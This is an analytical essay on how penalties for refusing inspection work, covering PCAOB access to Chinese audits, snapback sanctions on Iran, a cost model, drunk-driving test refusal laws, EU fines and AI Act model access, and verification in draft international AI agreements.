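After accounting scandals such as Enron's, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Inspectors read an auditor's working papers to see whether it properly checked its client's accounts. Auditors abroad must also submit to inspection, and most countries eventually let the inspectors in, but China did not. Its government argued that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections in China would infringe its sovereignty. Meanwhile, Chinese companies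 went on raising money in New York. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China and Hong Kong* (2022) says that getting full compliance took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress".

American regulators had some power to act in those years. In 2014 an administrative judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese arms of the four biggest accounting networks for withholding documents from it. The SEC settled a year later for $500,000 from each. A suspension would have left many listed companies without an auditor and hurt the Americans who owned their shares. Because that harm was immediate and the benefit was distant, putting off the decision always looked sensible.

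Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in 2020, the year Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented much of its sales. Under the Act, the PCAOB has to determine whether it is "unable to inspect or investigate completely" the audit firms in a foreign jurisdiction because of a position the authorities there have taken, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. The SEC then has to identify the companies that use those auditors. Under the original version, if the SEC identified a company three years in a row, it had to prohibit trading in the company's shares.

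The word "completely" in the trigger means that partial access counts as no access, so China could not stop the countdown by opening a few harmless files. The board must also find that a government's position is the obstacle, which makes the trigger narrower than the IAEA's inability to verify, since that can arise without anyone being at fault. The board does not have to find that any audit was bad or that any company cheated.

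The penalty also falls on companies that have not refused an inspection. A Chinese retailer with honest accounts would lose its listing because officials in Beijing would not let inspectors read its auditor's papers. It could hire an auditor the PCAOB could inspect, but if most of its business was in China, much of the audit work would still have to be done there. This is unfair to the retailer, but it is also how the Act put pressure on the Chinese government, which the SEC could not penalize directly except through its stakes in state companies.

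On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that it could not inspect or investigate completely in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions taken by Chinese authorities. The same day, the SEC's chair said in *Statement on the PCAOB's Actions* (Gensler, 2021) that the commission would identify each year the companies at risk of suspension. The first annual reports to count were those for 2021, so trading bans would have begun in 2024. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported that hundreds of Chinese companies faced delisting.

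China signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022, eight months after the determination. The PCAOB did not treat the signature as compliance and set three conditions: its staff alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, they would see complete working papers, and they could interview anyone involved in the audits. The National Law Review reports that staff tested the agreement through inspections and investigations in Hong Kong from September to November, without obstruction from Chinese authorities. On 15 December the PCAOB (2022) withdrew its determinations. Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* (2023) describes the withdrawal as resetting the countdown to delisting.

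Later that month Congress shortened the countdown from three years to two. If the 2021 determinations had still stood, trading bans could have begun in 2023. This became law only after China had opened its files, so it cannot have caused the concession by itself. But in June 2021 the Senate had already passed a bill to shorten the countdown, and Chinese negotiators knew they might have less time than the Act then allowed.

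The board published its first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. The PCAOB's chair called the rate unacceptable but said it was similar to what inspectors had found on their first visits to other countries. In November the board fined three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. The closed files did contain bad work, but that doesn't show that China had closed them to hide it, since the government would have had the same worries about secrecy if every audit had been excellent.

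### Why China gave way

The PCAOB credits the Act for the access it got. It has reason to flatter the legislature that gave it a new power, but the timing supports its claim. Fifteen years of requests had produced very little, and the agreement came eight months after a determination that carried a deadline.

China had also made access less risky for itself. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audit papers were the most likely to contain information the state considered secret. After they left, the inspectors would mostly be reviewing the audits of companies such as online retailers and electric car makers. Holding the inspections in Hong Kong also let China avoid having American officials go through files in Beijing.

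The economy probably mattered too, because losing access to American investors would have hurt China more in 2022 than in a boom. Its property market was in trouble that year, and Chinese technology shares had collapsed. In March 2022 the government said that it supported companies listing abroad and that talks with American regulators were making progress.

The threat of delisting was weaker than it looked, because many of the biggest Chinese companies had a second listing in Hong Kong, where their shareholders could have kept trading. A government that cared only about secrecy could have accepted the delistings and moved all the trading there.

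China most likely agreed because the Act forced a decision it could otherwise have postponed for another fifteen years, and because economic conditions and the departure of the state companies made agreeing the better choice. A similar law aimed at files that China could not exclude from the agreement, such as those of its arms manufacturers, would probably have led to delistings and no access.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act has no end date, so access in one year does not protect companies in later years. If Chinese authorities obstruct inspectors again, the PCAOB can issue a new determination, and the affected companies would then have two years before they faced a U.S. trading ban.

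### Sanctions that return unless the Council stops them

Congress could remove American regulators' discretion because it makes their rules. Automatic penalties are harder for the Security Council to arrange, since sanctions normally need nine votes out of 15 and any of the five permanent members can veto them. When the Council endorsed the Iran deal in July 2015, Resolution 2231 suspended the earlier sanctions conditionally. Under the procedure for restoring them, which became known as snapback, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

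Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it considered "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions then returned unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back on its own by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to stop their return.

Under resolution 2231, the accuser's notification was enough to start the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran, and nobody had to establish that the complaint was true. In drug law, by contrast, the FDA has to show a refusal, and in sport a hearing panel has to be satisfied. The only real check under the resolution was that the accuser had to be a participant in the nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the procedure in 2020. Nearly all the other Council members held that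 it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants, and they sent their notification on 28 August 2025. The British delegation later defended it, in the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, by citing more than 60 IAEA reports over six years on Iran's nuclear escalation. Keeping inspectors out was only part of the complaint, but restoring their access was central to the three governments' offer to postpone the sanctions. Iran would also have had to account for its highly enriched uranium and return to talks with the United States. The ten-year framework of resolution 2231 was due to expire that October, as the United Nations notes, so the three governments would have lost the power to act if they had waited two months to see how Iran behaved.

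On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions relief in place. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, and Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025) records the same result, four to nine. Each draft fell five votes short, so no permanent member needed to veto it. The reversed procedure still decided the outcome, because Russia and China would have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution even if it had the nine votes needed to pass. Under the 2231 procedure they could not stop the sanctions from returning, and six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September, according to Britain.

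According to Farrey, those resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water projects. They also include an arms embargo.

### The objections, and the empty chair

RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia's envoy said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In December 2025 Russia and China argued that resolution 2231 had expired in October and that the Council no longer had a mandate to consider Iran's nuclear programme. Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown* reports that China's envoy found "legal and procedural loopholes" in the European move.

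The argument about expiry is circular. By its own terms, Resolution 2231 would not expire on schedule if the old sanctions had already returned. The sanctions therefore lapsed in October only if the September procedure was invalid.

A better objection is that Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. Iran could fairly say that it had already lost much of what it was promised. A court might have given that argument some weight, and might also have asked whether Iran could safely admit inspectors two months after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The procedure didn't require anyone to consider either point. Council members could take them into account when they voted, but Iran needed nine votes and no vetoes, which it had no chance of getting.

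Enforcement has been poor. UN sanctions depend on a committee of Council members and a panel of experts who trace forbidden shipments and name the companies behind them. In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could re-create that panel, and so far they have not. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee and lost by 11 votes to 2, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Six months later, The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee still had no chair and no panel of experts, and quoted Russia's ambassador saying Moscow would not allow the sanctions "under any circumstances".

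Resolution 2231 prevented a veto from blocking the decision to restore sanctions, but a veto can still block efforts to apply them. Each government now follows its own legal view. The European Union and Britain restored their measures within days of the deadline, while Russia and China treat the sanctions as void.

The sanctions on Iran are also hard to lift. A factory leaves the FDA's Red List by letting inspectors in. But even if Iran opened every site tomorrow, the sanctions would remain until the UN Security Council passed a resolution to lift them, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iraq faced the same obstacle in the 1990s, and its leaders cooperated less as they lost hope of relief.

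### Credibility and what it costs

A threat to punish refusal is hard to believe if carrying it out hurts the punisher and somebody has to choose to do it each time. The SEC's 2015 settlement and the 15 months the IAEA's Board took to report Iran to the UN Security Council both illustrate this. An automatic rule makes the penalty the default, so anyone who wants to spare the refusing party has to act publicly, by changing a law or winning a vote. The refusing party can no longer count on delay and division to protect it.

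Once the rule has taken effect, nobody weighs the reason for a refusal, so compliant parties with serious secrets receive the same penalty as violators. Drafters usually try to soften this with a flexible word in the trigger, such as a "reasonable" explanation to the FDA or a "compelling" justification for missing a drug test. Such a word shifts the judgement to whoever interprets it, and the rule is only as automatic as that person's authority is secure. The PCAOB could decide what "completely" meant because the penalty didn't depend on anyone else's agreement. When three European governments decided what "significant" meant, two permanent members of the Security Council ignored them. Resolution 1441 on Iraq also left the authority to interpret its terms unsettled, with worse results.

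Mistakes matter less if the penalty stops when access begins. A factory that the FDA lists by mistake loses some sales but can end the ban by admitting inspectors, whereas an athlete who serves a wrongful two-year ban never gets those seasons back. A rule that does not require proof of guilt should therefore carry a penalty that the refusing party can quickly end by itself. Harsher penalties, which continue after access is granted, need evidence about what an inspection would have found.

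An automatic penalty also has to take away something the punisher controls. The FDA can stop a foreign drug at the border, but an import alert doesn't work against a factory inside the United States. Hartmann and Oestreich mention a company in Puerto Rico that escaped an import alert for that reason. The SEC controls trading on American exchanges, and sports bodies control who may compete. The Security Council controls no trade itself and can only tell governments to stop trading, so its sanctions hurt Iran less if China and Russia keep doing business with it.

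Controlling a benefit is not enough to penalise refusal if the punisher needs the benefit as much as the refuser does. ProPublica found that since 2013 the FDA had exempted drugs from more than 20 foreign factories from its import bans to prevent shortages. The agency had banned those factories for bad manufacturing, not for refusing inspectors, but a hospital running out of a chemotherapy drug needs it just as badly in either case. A manufacturer that supplies most of a vital medicine could probably keep inspectors waiting longer than a maker of hand sanitiser could, despite section 501(j).

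## Setting the cost of refusal against the cost of being caught

An automatic penalty for refusal does not help if it is too small. A violator who expects inspectors to find something will compare the consequences of refusing with those of being caught, and choose the less severe. A small model shows how severe each should be relative to the other, and American drunk-driving laws offer a partial test of it.

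### Three prices for refusing

In the model, inspectors ask a party for access. If a violator lets them in, they catch it with probability p and it suffers a penalty C, so its expected loss is pC. A party that refuses loses R, whether or not it has done anything wrong. A compliant party that admits inspectors loses secrets worth s. The model at first leaves out false alarms and any secrets that a violator would lose. It also assumes that inspectors have good leads, so they ask every violator for access but so few compliant parties that no party counts the risk of inspection as a drawback of complying.

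If C is 100, p is 0.6 and s is 30, letting inspectors in costs a violator 60 on average and a compliant party 30.

| Cost of refusing (R) | Compliant parties | Violators | What a refusal reveals | Average cost of violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refuse | Refuse | Nothing | 20 |
| 40 | Admit inspectors | Refuse | A certain violation | 40 |
| 70 | Admit inspectors | Admit inspectors | Nobody refuses | 60 |

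If the penalty for refusing is 20, everyone does better by refusing. At 40, compliant parties would rather lose their secrets than take the penalty, so only violators refuse. Refusal then proves a violation, but the violators' penalty is only 40. At 70, violators also let the inspectors in, because a 60% chance of a penalty of 100 is better than a certain penalty of 70.

A violation that gains the violator 50 is worthwhile under the first two penalties but not the third. Any R above 50 would deter it. If R were 55, violators would still refuse inspection, but they would lose 5 more than they gained from the violation.

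In general, a violator expects to lose the smaller of R, the loss from refusing inspection, and pC, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Once R exceeds pC, raising R adds no deterrence because violators already let the inspectors in. If inspectors catch 60% of violators and the penalty is 100, violators lose 60 on average whether R is 70 or 700. Deterring a violation worth 80 would require catching more than 80% of violators or raising the penalty above about 133.

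People drafting an agreement will rarely know p, but setting R above C works whatever p is, because pC can never exceed C. It also ensures that better inspections increase deterrence. If new equipment raised p to 0.95, violators facing an R of 70 would switch to refusing and lose 70. With R at 110, they would let the inspectors in and lose 95 on average. The anti-doping code comes close to this rule for steroids, since refusing a test and failing one usually bring the same ban.

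The cost of refusal that makes a refusal the strongest evidence of violation differs from the cost that best deters violations. If a council noticed that only violators refuse when the cost is 40, it might decide to punish every refuser as a proven violator. That would raise the real cost of refusing to 100 or more, so violators would start admitting inspectors and the council would lose its perfect evidence. But there would also be fewer violations, so the council would be better off overall.

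### False alarms and valuable secrets

If inspectors wrongly find a violation at a fraction f of compliant sites, admitting them costs a compliant party s + fC on average. With f at 5%, this cost rises from 30 to 35, and compliant parties still admit inspectors when R is 40. With f at 15%, it rises to 45, so they refuse alongside the violators, and refusal is again no evidence of violation. If R were 70, compliant parties would admit inspectors even at the 15% error rate, but they would pay an average of 15 in undeserved penalties. Accurate inspections and the right to appeal findings therefore matter more as the cost of refusal rises.

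Secrets also vary in value, and violators have them too. Suppose that in both groups 80% of parties have secrets worth 30, 15% have secrets worth 80 and 5% have secrets worth 150, and that there are no false alarms. If the cost of refusal, R, is 110, only the 5% of compliant parties with the most valuable secrets refuse. Violators also risk punishment, which adds 60 to their expected cost of letting inspectors in. That cost is then 90, 140 or 210, so 20% of violators refuse. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if one suspected party in ten is a violator, most of those that refuse are compliant and are protecting lawful secrets.

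So even when refusing is worse for a party than being caught, a refusal does not prove guilt. Raising R to 200 would make every compliant party accept inspection, but some would lose secrets worth 150 to clear themselves of violations they had not committed. They might prefer to leave the agreement, which limits how high R can go, since no party will accept a larger loss for refusing an inspection than for withdrawing. Managed access is usually a better remedy. If it cut the loss from 150 to 40, these parties would let inspectors in even if R were only 50.

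Visiting everyone would change the result too, because complying would then cost 30 in lost secrets. A violator with the same secrets would refuse at an R of 70, because letting inspectors in would cost it 90. It would end up only 40 worse off than if it had complied, so a violation worth 50 would be profitable again until R rose above 80. If violators have secrets to lose, the rule that works for any p is to set R above C + s.

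### Drivers who will not take the test

Under implied-consent laws in the United States, drivers accept alcohol testing as a condition of using the roads. Those who refuse a test usually lose their licence for a time, though the penalties differ from state to state. New York passed the first such law in 1953, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), and all 50 states now have one.

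Breath tests are accurate, so p is high for a driver who is over the limit, and an innocent driver reveals little private information by taking one. Unlike in the model, a driver who refuses can still be convicted, because prosecutors can rely on an officer's account of slurred speech or a smell of alcohol. A driver who refuses therefore faces R plus some chance of C.

Many states added heavier drunk-driving penalties for repeat offenders and for drivers with very high alcohol readings, without a matching increase in the penalties for refusing a test. The Supreme Court observed that this gave drivers who feared the heavier penalties a reason to refuse.

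In New Hampshire, drivers face a six-month licence suspension whether they refuse a test or fail it, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. But a failed test also helps prosecutors to win a conviction, which brings a suspension of at least nine months and a $500 fine for a first offence. Police in the state arrested 658 people for impaired driving between 1 January and 11 March 2026, and 494 of them (75%) refused testing, according to the City of Rochester's *75% of impaired drivers refused test in 2026* (2026).

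In April 2026 Governor Kelly Ayotte signed a law that will raise the suspension for refusing the test to nine months, starting on 1 January 2027, according to NHPR's *Refusing a breathalyzer test in NH will bring a longer license suspension* (2026). She had first backed a full year. The new suspension matches the minimum for a first conviction, but a driver who refuses and escapes conviction still avoids the fine and the criminal record. Repeat offenders have even more to gain from refusing because they can go to jail if convicted. Under the model, the law will therefore probably persuade some first offenders to take the test but have less effect on repeat offenders.

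The length of the suspension cannot fully explain refusal rates. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Rhode Island and Vermont also suspend licences for at least six months for refusing, but that the refusal rate is about 71% in Rhode Island and 22% in Vermont.

### What the Supreme Court allows

States can also make refusing riskier by letting prosecutors tell the jury about it. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), police stopped a man who had driven past a stop sign, and he staggered as he got out of his car. They asked him to take a blood test and warned that he could lose his licence for a year if he refused. He refused, saying, "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." State law allowed prosecutors to use a refusal as evidence, but the state courts ruled that this would violate his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

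The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting. It reasoned that the state could lawfully have forced him to take the test, so letting him choose between the test and a refusal that counted against him was not compulsion. The police had not told him that his refusal could be used at trial, but the Court held that the warning about his licence was enough to show him that refusing was not a "safe harbor". The Court was more lenient towards the accuser than the WTO's Appellate Body, which advised panels to warn governments that a refusal could count against them.

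The Court added that the state wanted drivers to take the test because a positive result supports a "far stronger" inference of drunkenness than a refusal does. A state that relies on refusal as evidence accepts a weaker case in exchange for discouraging refusals.

*Birchfield* concerned states that had gone further and made refusal a crime. Danny Birchfield drove into a ditch in North Dakota, and a roadside breath test put his blood alcohol at about three times the limit. He then refused a blood test and was convicted of refusing. In Minnesota, police suspected William Bernard of driving a truck that had got stuck in a river, and he refused a breath test. Because he had four earlier convictions for impaired driving, he faced at least three years in prison for refusing.

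The Court ruled for Birchfield and against Bernard. Police do not need a warrant to require a breath test after a lawful drunk-driving arrest, so a state may make it a crime to refuse the test. A blood test pierces the skin and can detect other drugs, and a breath test usually provides all the evidence police need. States therefore may not make it a crime to refuse a blood test unless police have a warrant or an emergency justifies going without one. The Court did not change the older licence penalties or the use of refusal as evidence.

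In the model's terms, the Court allowed a high R where s is small, and a lower R where s is larger and a less revealing test would do. Inspection agreements could do the same by reserving their heaviest penalties for parties that reject managed access and setting lighter ones for refusing unlimited access. Courts have also dealt with partial access in drunk-driving cases, holding that a driver who deliberately blows too weakly or too briefly has refused the test.

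### Do higher penalties reduce refusals?

Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup (2005), in *Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement*, asked every state how many alcohol tests its police had requested and how many drivers had refused. In the latest year with figures, usually 2001, the rates ranged from 5% in California to 85% in Rhode Island, with an average of 25%. They then compared states with different laws:

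| Law | Average refusal rate in states with it | In states without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is an offence in itself | 17.6% | 26% |
| Drivers who refuse may not drive at all for a set period | 23% | 28% |
| Extra penalties for very high alcohol readings | 26% | 22% |

All three differences are in the direction the model predicts. The first two laws raise R and are associated with fewer refusals, and the third raises C and is associated with more. But none of the differences is statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. The comparison also had little power to detect an effect. Only seven of the states that penalised refusal as an offence had usable figures, and one of them, Ohio, had a refusal rate of 40%. The seven laws also differed. California's applied only to drivers later convicted of drunk driving, while Minnesota's applied to anyone who refused.

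A guide by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that published the study, cites Zwicker and colleagues for the claim that refusal rates appear lower where refusing is penalised more heavily than failing. That claim is stronger than these numbers justify. The guide's recommendation to penalise refusal more than failure is sensible, but it rests more on the logic of incentives than on this evidence.

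Changes within a state are more informative, because many of the factors that differ between states stay the same. Minnesota's refusal rate fell from 24% in 1988, the year before its first law making refusal a crime took effect, to 12% in 2011, while the national average rose from 19% to 24% over roughly the same period. The Supreme Court said only that the law "may partly explain" the low rate. That caution is reasonable, since this is one state and other things could have changed over 23 years.

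Another change in Minnesota raised C. In 1998 the state introduced tougher penalties for drivers with very high alcohol readings, which should have made refusing more attractive. Zwicker and colleagues describe an evaluation that found refusals fell among first-time offenders and hardly changed among drivers with earlier convictions. They suggest that the state's strict law on refusal may be the reason. That would fit the model, in which raising C does not cause refusals as long as R stays above pC.

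Florida made a second refusal a crime in the early 2000s, yet its reported refusal rate rose from 37% in 2001 to 82% in 2011. The 2011 figure is hard to trust. In *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (2014), Namuswe, Coleman and Berning list about 27,000 test requests in Florida that year and about 197,000 in California, a gap much larger than the difference in population. They warn that most states recorded only refusals and failed tests. Leaving out drivers who passed inflates the refusal rate.

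Every comparison between states has the same problem. Some states estimated the number of requests from convictions, and record-keeping changed from one survey to the next. Legislatures may also toughen the law because refusals are common, as New Hampshire's did, and this would hide some of the law's effect when states are compared. Florida made a first refusal a misdemeanour from October 2025, according to the Florida Senate's summary of the bill. Careful records from before and after that date would be a much better test than any of these surveys.

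Many drivers also do not know the penalties. Zwicker and colleagues found that three-quarters of drivers who refused the test in Connecticut were first offenders who would have received a much lighter licence penalty by taking it and failing. Courts usually dismissed first offenders' criminal cases after an alcohol education programme, so refusing did not help them in the criminal case either. In Oklahoma, every driver was better off refusing, but most first offenders reportedly took the test. Governments have lawyers and more time to decide, so they should respond to a published penalty more reliably than drunk drivers do.

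### Whether refusing works

Refusing a breath test is attractive only if it helps the driver avoid punishment. *Breath Test Refusals and Their Effect on DWI Prosecutions* (Jones and Nichols, 2012) compared drivers who refused with drivers who took the test in five cities and counties, chosen for their different laws and refusal rates. Drivers who refused were convicted much more often in Ramsey County, Minnesota, and much less often in King County, Washington. The difference was small in the other three places. Convicted drivers consistently received heavier sentences if they had refused.

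Ramsey County and Omaha, Nebraska, had the highest conviction rates, both for drivers who refused and for those who took the test. Their states had the lowest refusal rates of the five and punished refusal as severely as drunk driving, as the model would predict. But both sites also prosecuted a very high share of the people arrested, which would discourage refusals whatever the penalty, and five sites are too few to separate the two effects.

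Some states make refusal pointless by getting the evidence anyway. An officer gets a warrant from a judge, and a technician draws the driver's blood, by force if necessary. NHTSA cites a study of four states that found warrants may reduce refusals and lead to more guilty pleas and convictions. An international inspectorate cannot force a government to give up evidence this way, so it depends much more on getting R right.

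None of this research shows that higher penalties for refusal stop people from driving drunk. NHTSA notes that nobody has studied their effect on alcohol-related crashes. The evidence from drivers therefore gives some support to the model's account of who refuses but does not test its claim about deterring violations.

### European fines for obstruction

European competition law sets R far below C. Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection, and up to 10% for taking part in a cartel. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of €100 million for keeping inspectors out and €1 billion if they find a cartel. If it expected the maximum fine in each case and obstruction reliably hid the evidence, it would lose less by obstructing whenever inspectors had more than a 10% chance of finding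 the cartel.

The gap is smaller in practice because obstruction does not end the case. National police can help the inspectors get in, and the Commission can treat obstruction as a reason to increase a cartel fine. It can also charge a company that keeps refusing an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company in the example, that is about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million over a year. Daily penalties work well when a company refuses entry, because it can let the inspectors in at any time, but they cannot bring back destroyed documents. The 1% ceiling therefore matters most when someone destroys evidence.

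In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American maker of scents and flavourings, €15.9 million after a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. The fine was about 0.15% of the company's turnover, after the Commission halved it because the company cooperated afterwards. A manager with proof of a cartel on his phone might still think deleting it was worth the risk.

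### One ceiling in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for denying the European Commission access to a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, as for breaking the Act's rules on such models. The Commission can evaluate these models and demand access to them for that purpose. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for providers that act intentionally or negligently as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information or supplying misleading information, and to ignoring measures the Commission has requested.

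If the Commission imposed the maximum for both, R would equal C, and no provider could lower its expected fine by refusing. But the Commission might well fine a provider less for a dispute over access than for releasing a dangerous model, which would restore the incentive to refuse. Companies at least know that obstruction carries the lower fine under competition law, but they won't know whether the same is true under the AI Act until the first decisions.

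A provider may also risk more than a fine. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Losing the European market could cost a leading provider far more than 3% of its turnover. If an evaluation were likely to lead to a recall, and refusing it brought only a fine, the provider would do better to refuse.

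The European Commission can partly close this gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Denying access might count as prima facie evidence. The urgent risk is harder to establish, because the Commission may need access to the model to find out how dangerous it is. A rule that suspended a model's sale until the provider granted access would solve this problem, much as the FDA's Red List does for drugs.

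The same regulation partly defines what counts as refusal. Each demand for access must specify a deadline and the technical means, and the provider may not add constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so a slow or severely limited connection could break the rules even if the provider had nominally granted access. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

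The access may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the test, since a provider that could watch it might adjust the model to pass. But the provider then can't check what the evaluators looked at or copied, which Daley wanted the inspected party to be able to do. Evaluators have to keep what they learn confidential, but a company that doubts their security will still see this kind of access as a high s, and the Birchfield ruling suggests asking for something less revealing first.

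The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone for denying access. It has up to five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period.

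*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July. If a team that small would find a serious breach only one time in five, a provider facing a penalty of 100 for the breach would expect to pay 20, whatever the fine for refusing inspection. A higher fine for refusal would get evaluators access to the model, but the Commission would need more or better evaluators to raise the expected penalty for a breach.

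## Refusal in proposed AI agreements

People who draft agreements on advanced AI have thought far more about detecting violations than about what should happen when a state refuses an inspection. Scher and Thiergart deliberately left enforcement out of their survey. The most complete draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Even in that draft, the rules on refusal are spread across several articles.

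The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². States must also declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and keep it in a monitored facility.

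### What the MIRI draft does about refusal

Under Article X, a state has 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, calls for a challenge inspection. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may check the people and vehicles that leave it. This rule is stricter than the one for chemical weapons inspectors, who may not search people or personal cars. The stricter rule makes sense for AI because someone could carry a whole model out on a pocket-sized drive.

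Article X sets no penalty for refusing inspectors entry at hour 24, and neither Article XI, on disputes, nor Article XII, on the use of force, mentions refusal. To respond to a refusal, the other parties would still have to use one of those two articles.

Article XI gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, after which the complaining party can go to the Council. Refusing an inspection that the Council has called plainly breaks Article X, so the Council could find a violation without deciding what was in the building. It could then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, or do nothing.

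Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Article XII lets any party take them as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of certain articles. These include the ban on large training runs and the duty to declare clusters, but not Article X. They also include Article I, which obliges parties to carry out all the verification arrangements, so refusing an inspection could arguably violate a listed article. That would still not be enough to justify Protective Actions, because Article XII also requires activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". A refusal could therefore count only as evidence of such activities, and the draft does not indicate how much weight to give it.

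The draft is firmer about activities that a state has declared. Anyone who wants to train a model above the 10²² threshold must submit the code and data, and the run can be denied if the agreement's technical staff don't get enough access. Operators must power off chips whose use the staff cannot verify, and chip factories must stop production if the staff cannot track them. Like the FDA's Red List, these rules impose a penalty without proof of cheating and lift it once access is given. But they do little about the undeclared sites that challenge inspections are meant for, because a state that is hiding a cluster never asks for a permit.

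A bigger gap is that the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, could each veto an inspection of its own site and so would never have to refuse one. They are the Council's only initial members, and Article III requires consensus for all its proactive decisions. Either country could presumably also veto a finding against itself under Article XI. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide from May 2026, suggests that the Council could act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but it would initially have no neutral member in a dispute between the United States and China.

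The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the treaty. In that version, *Article X* sets the same 24-hour deadline and also has no provision on refusal, but it lets a majority of the Council approve an inspection. A suspected state on a council of seven could not block an inspection alone, but on a council of two it could, because a majority would require both members.

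Both versions also allow the inspected state to stall. It must approve the individual inspectors, and although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved names, the article sets no separate deadline for that approval. Each state faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a refused request did not count toward the quota, but neither AI text specifies whether it would count toward this limit.

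### What other proposals add

The most direct statement about refusal is in a footnote to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It suggests that other states could presume that an uncooperative party had committed a substantive violation, or could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. It cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the presumption. That precedent is weaker than the footnote implies, because the IAEA's Board never presumed that North Korea had diverted plutonium. The Board's response was closer to the procedural option.

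The same paper makes refusal less damaging by relying on six largely independent kinds of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If a state blocks one of them, the other five could still reveal a violation. According to the paper, however, states will probably be able to get around the chip features and network devices until engineers have done much more work on them.

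In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and noted that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. To address the veto, they proposed automatic triggers in June 2026, so that unusual computing activity would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. A state could still refuse the inspection, and the proposal sets no penalty for refusing. It also leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be. If harmless anomalies often set them off, innocent states will receive more requests and refuse more of them.

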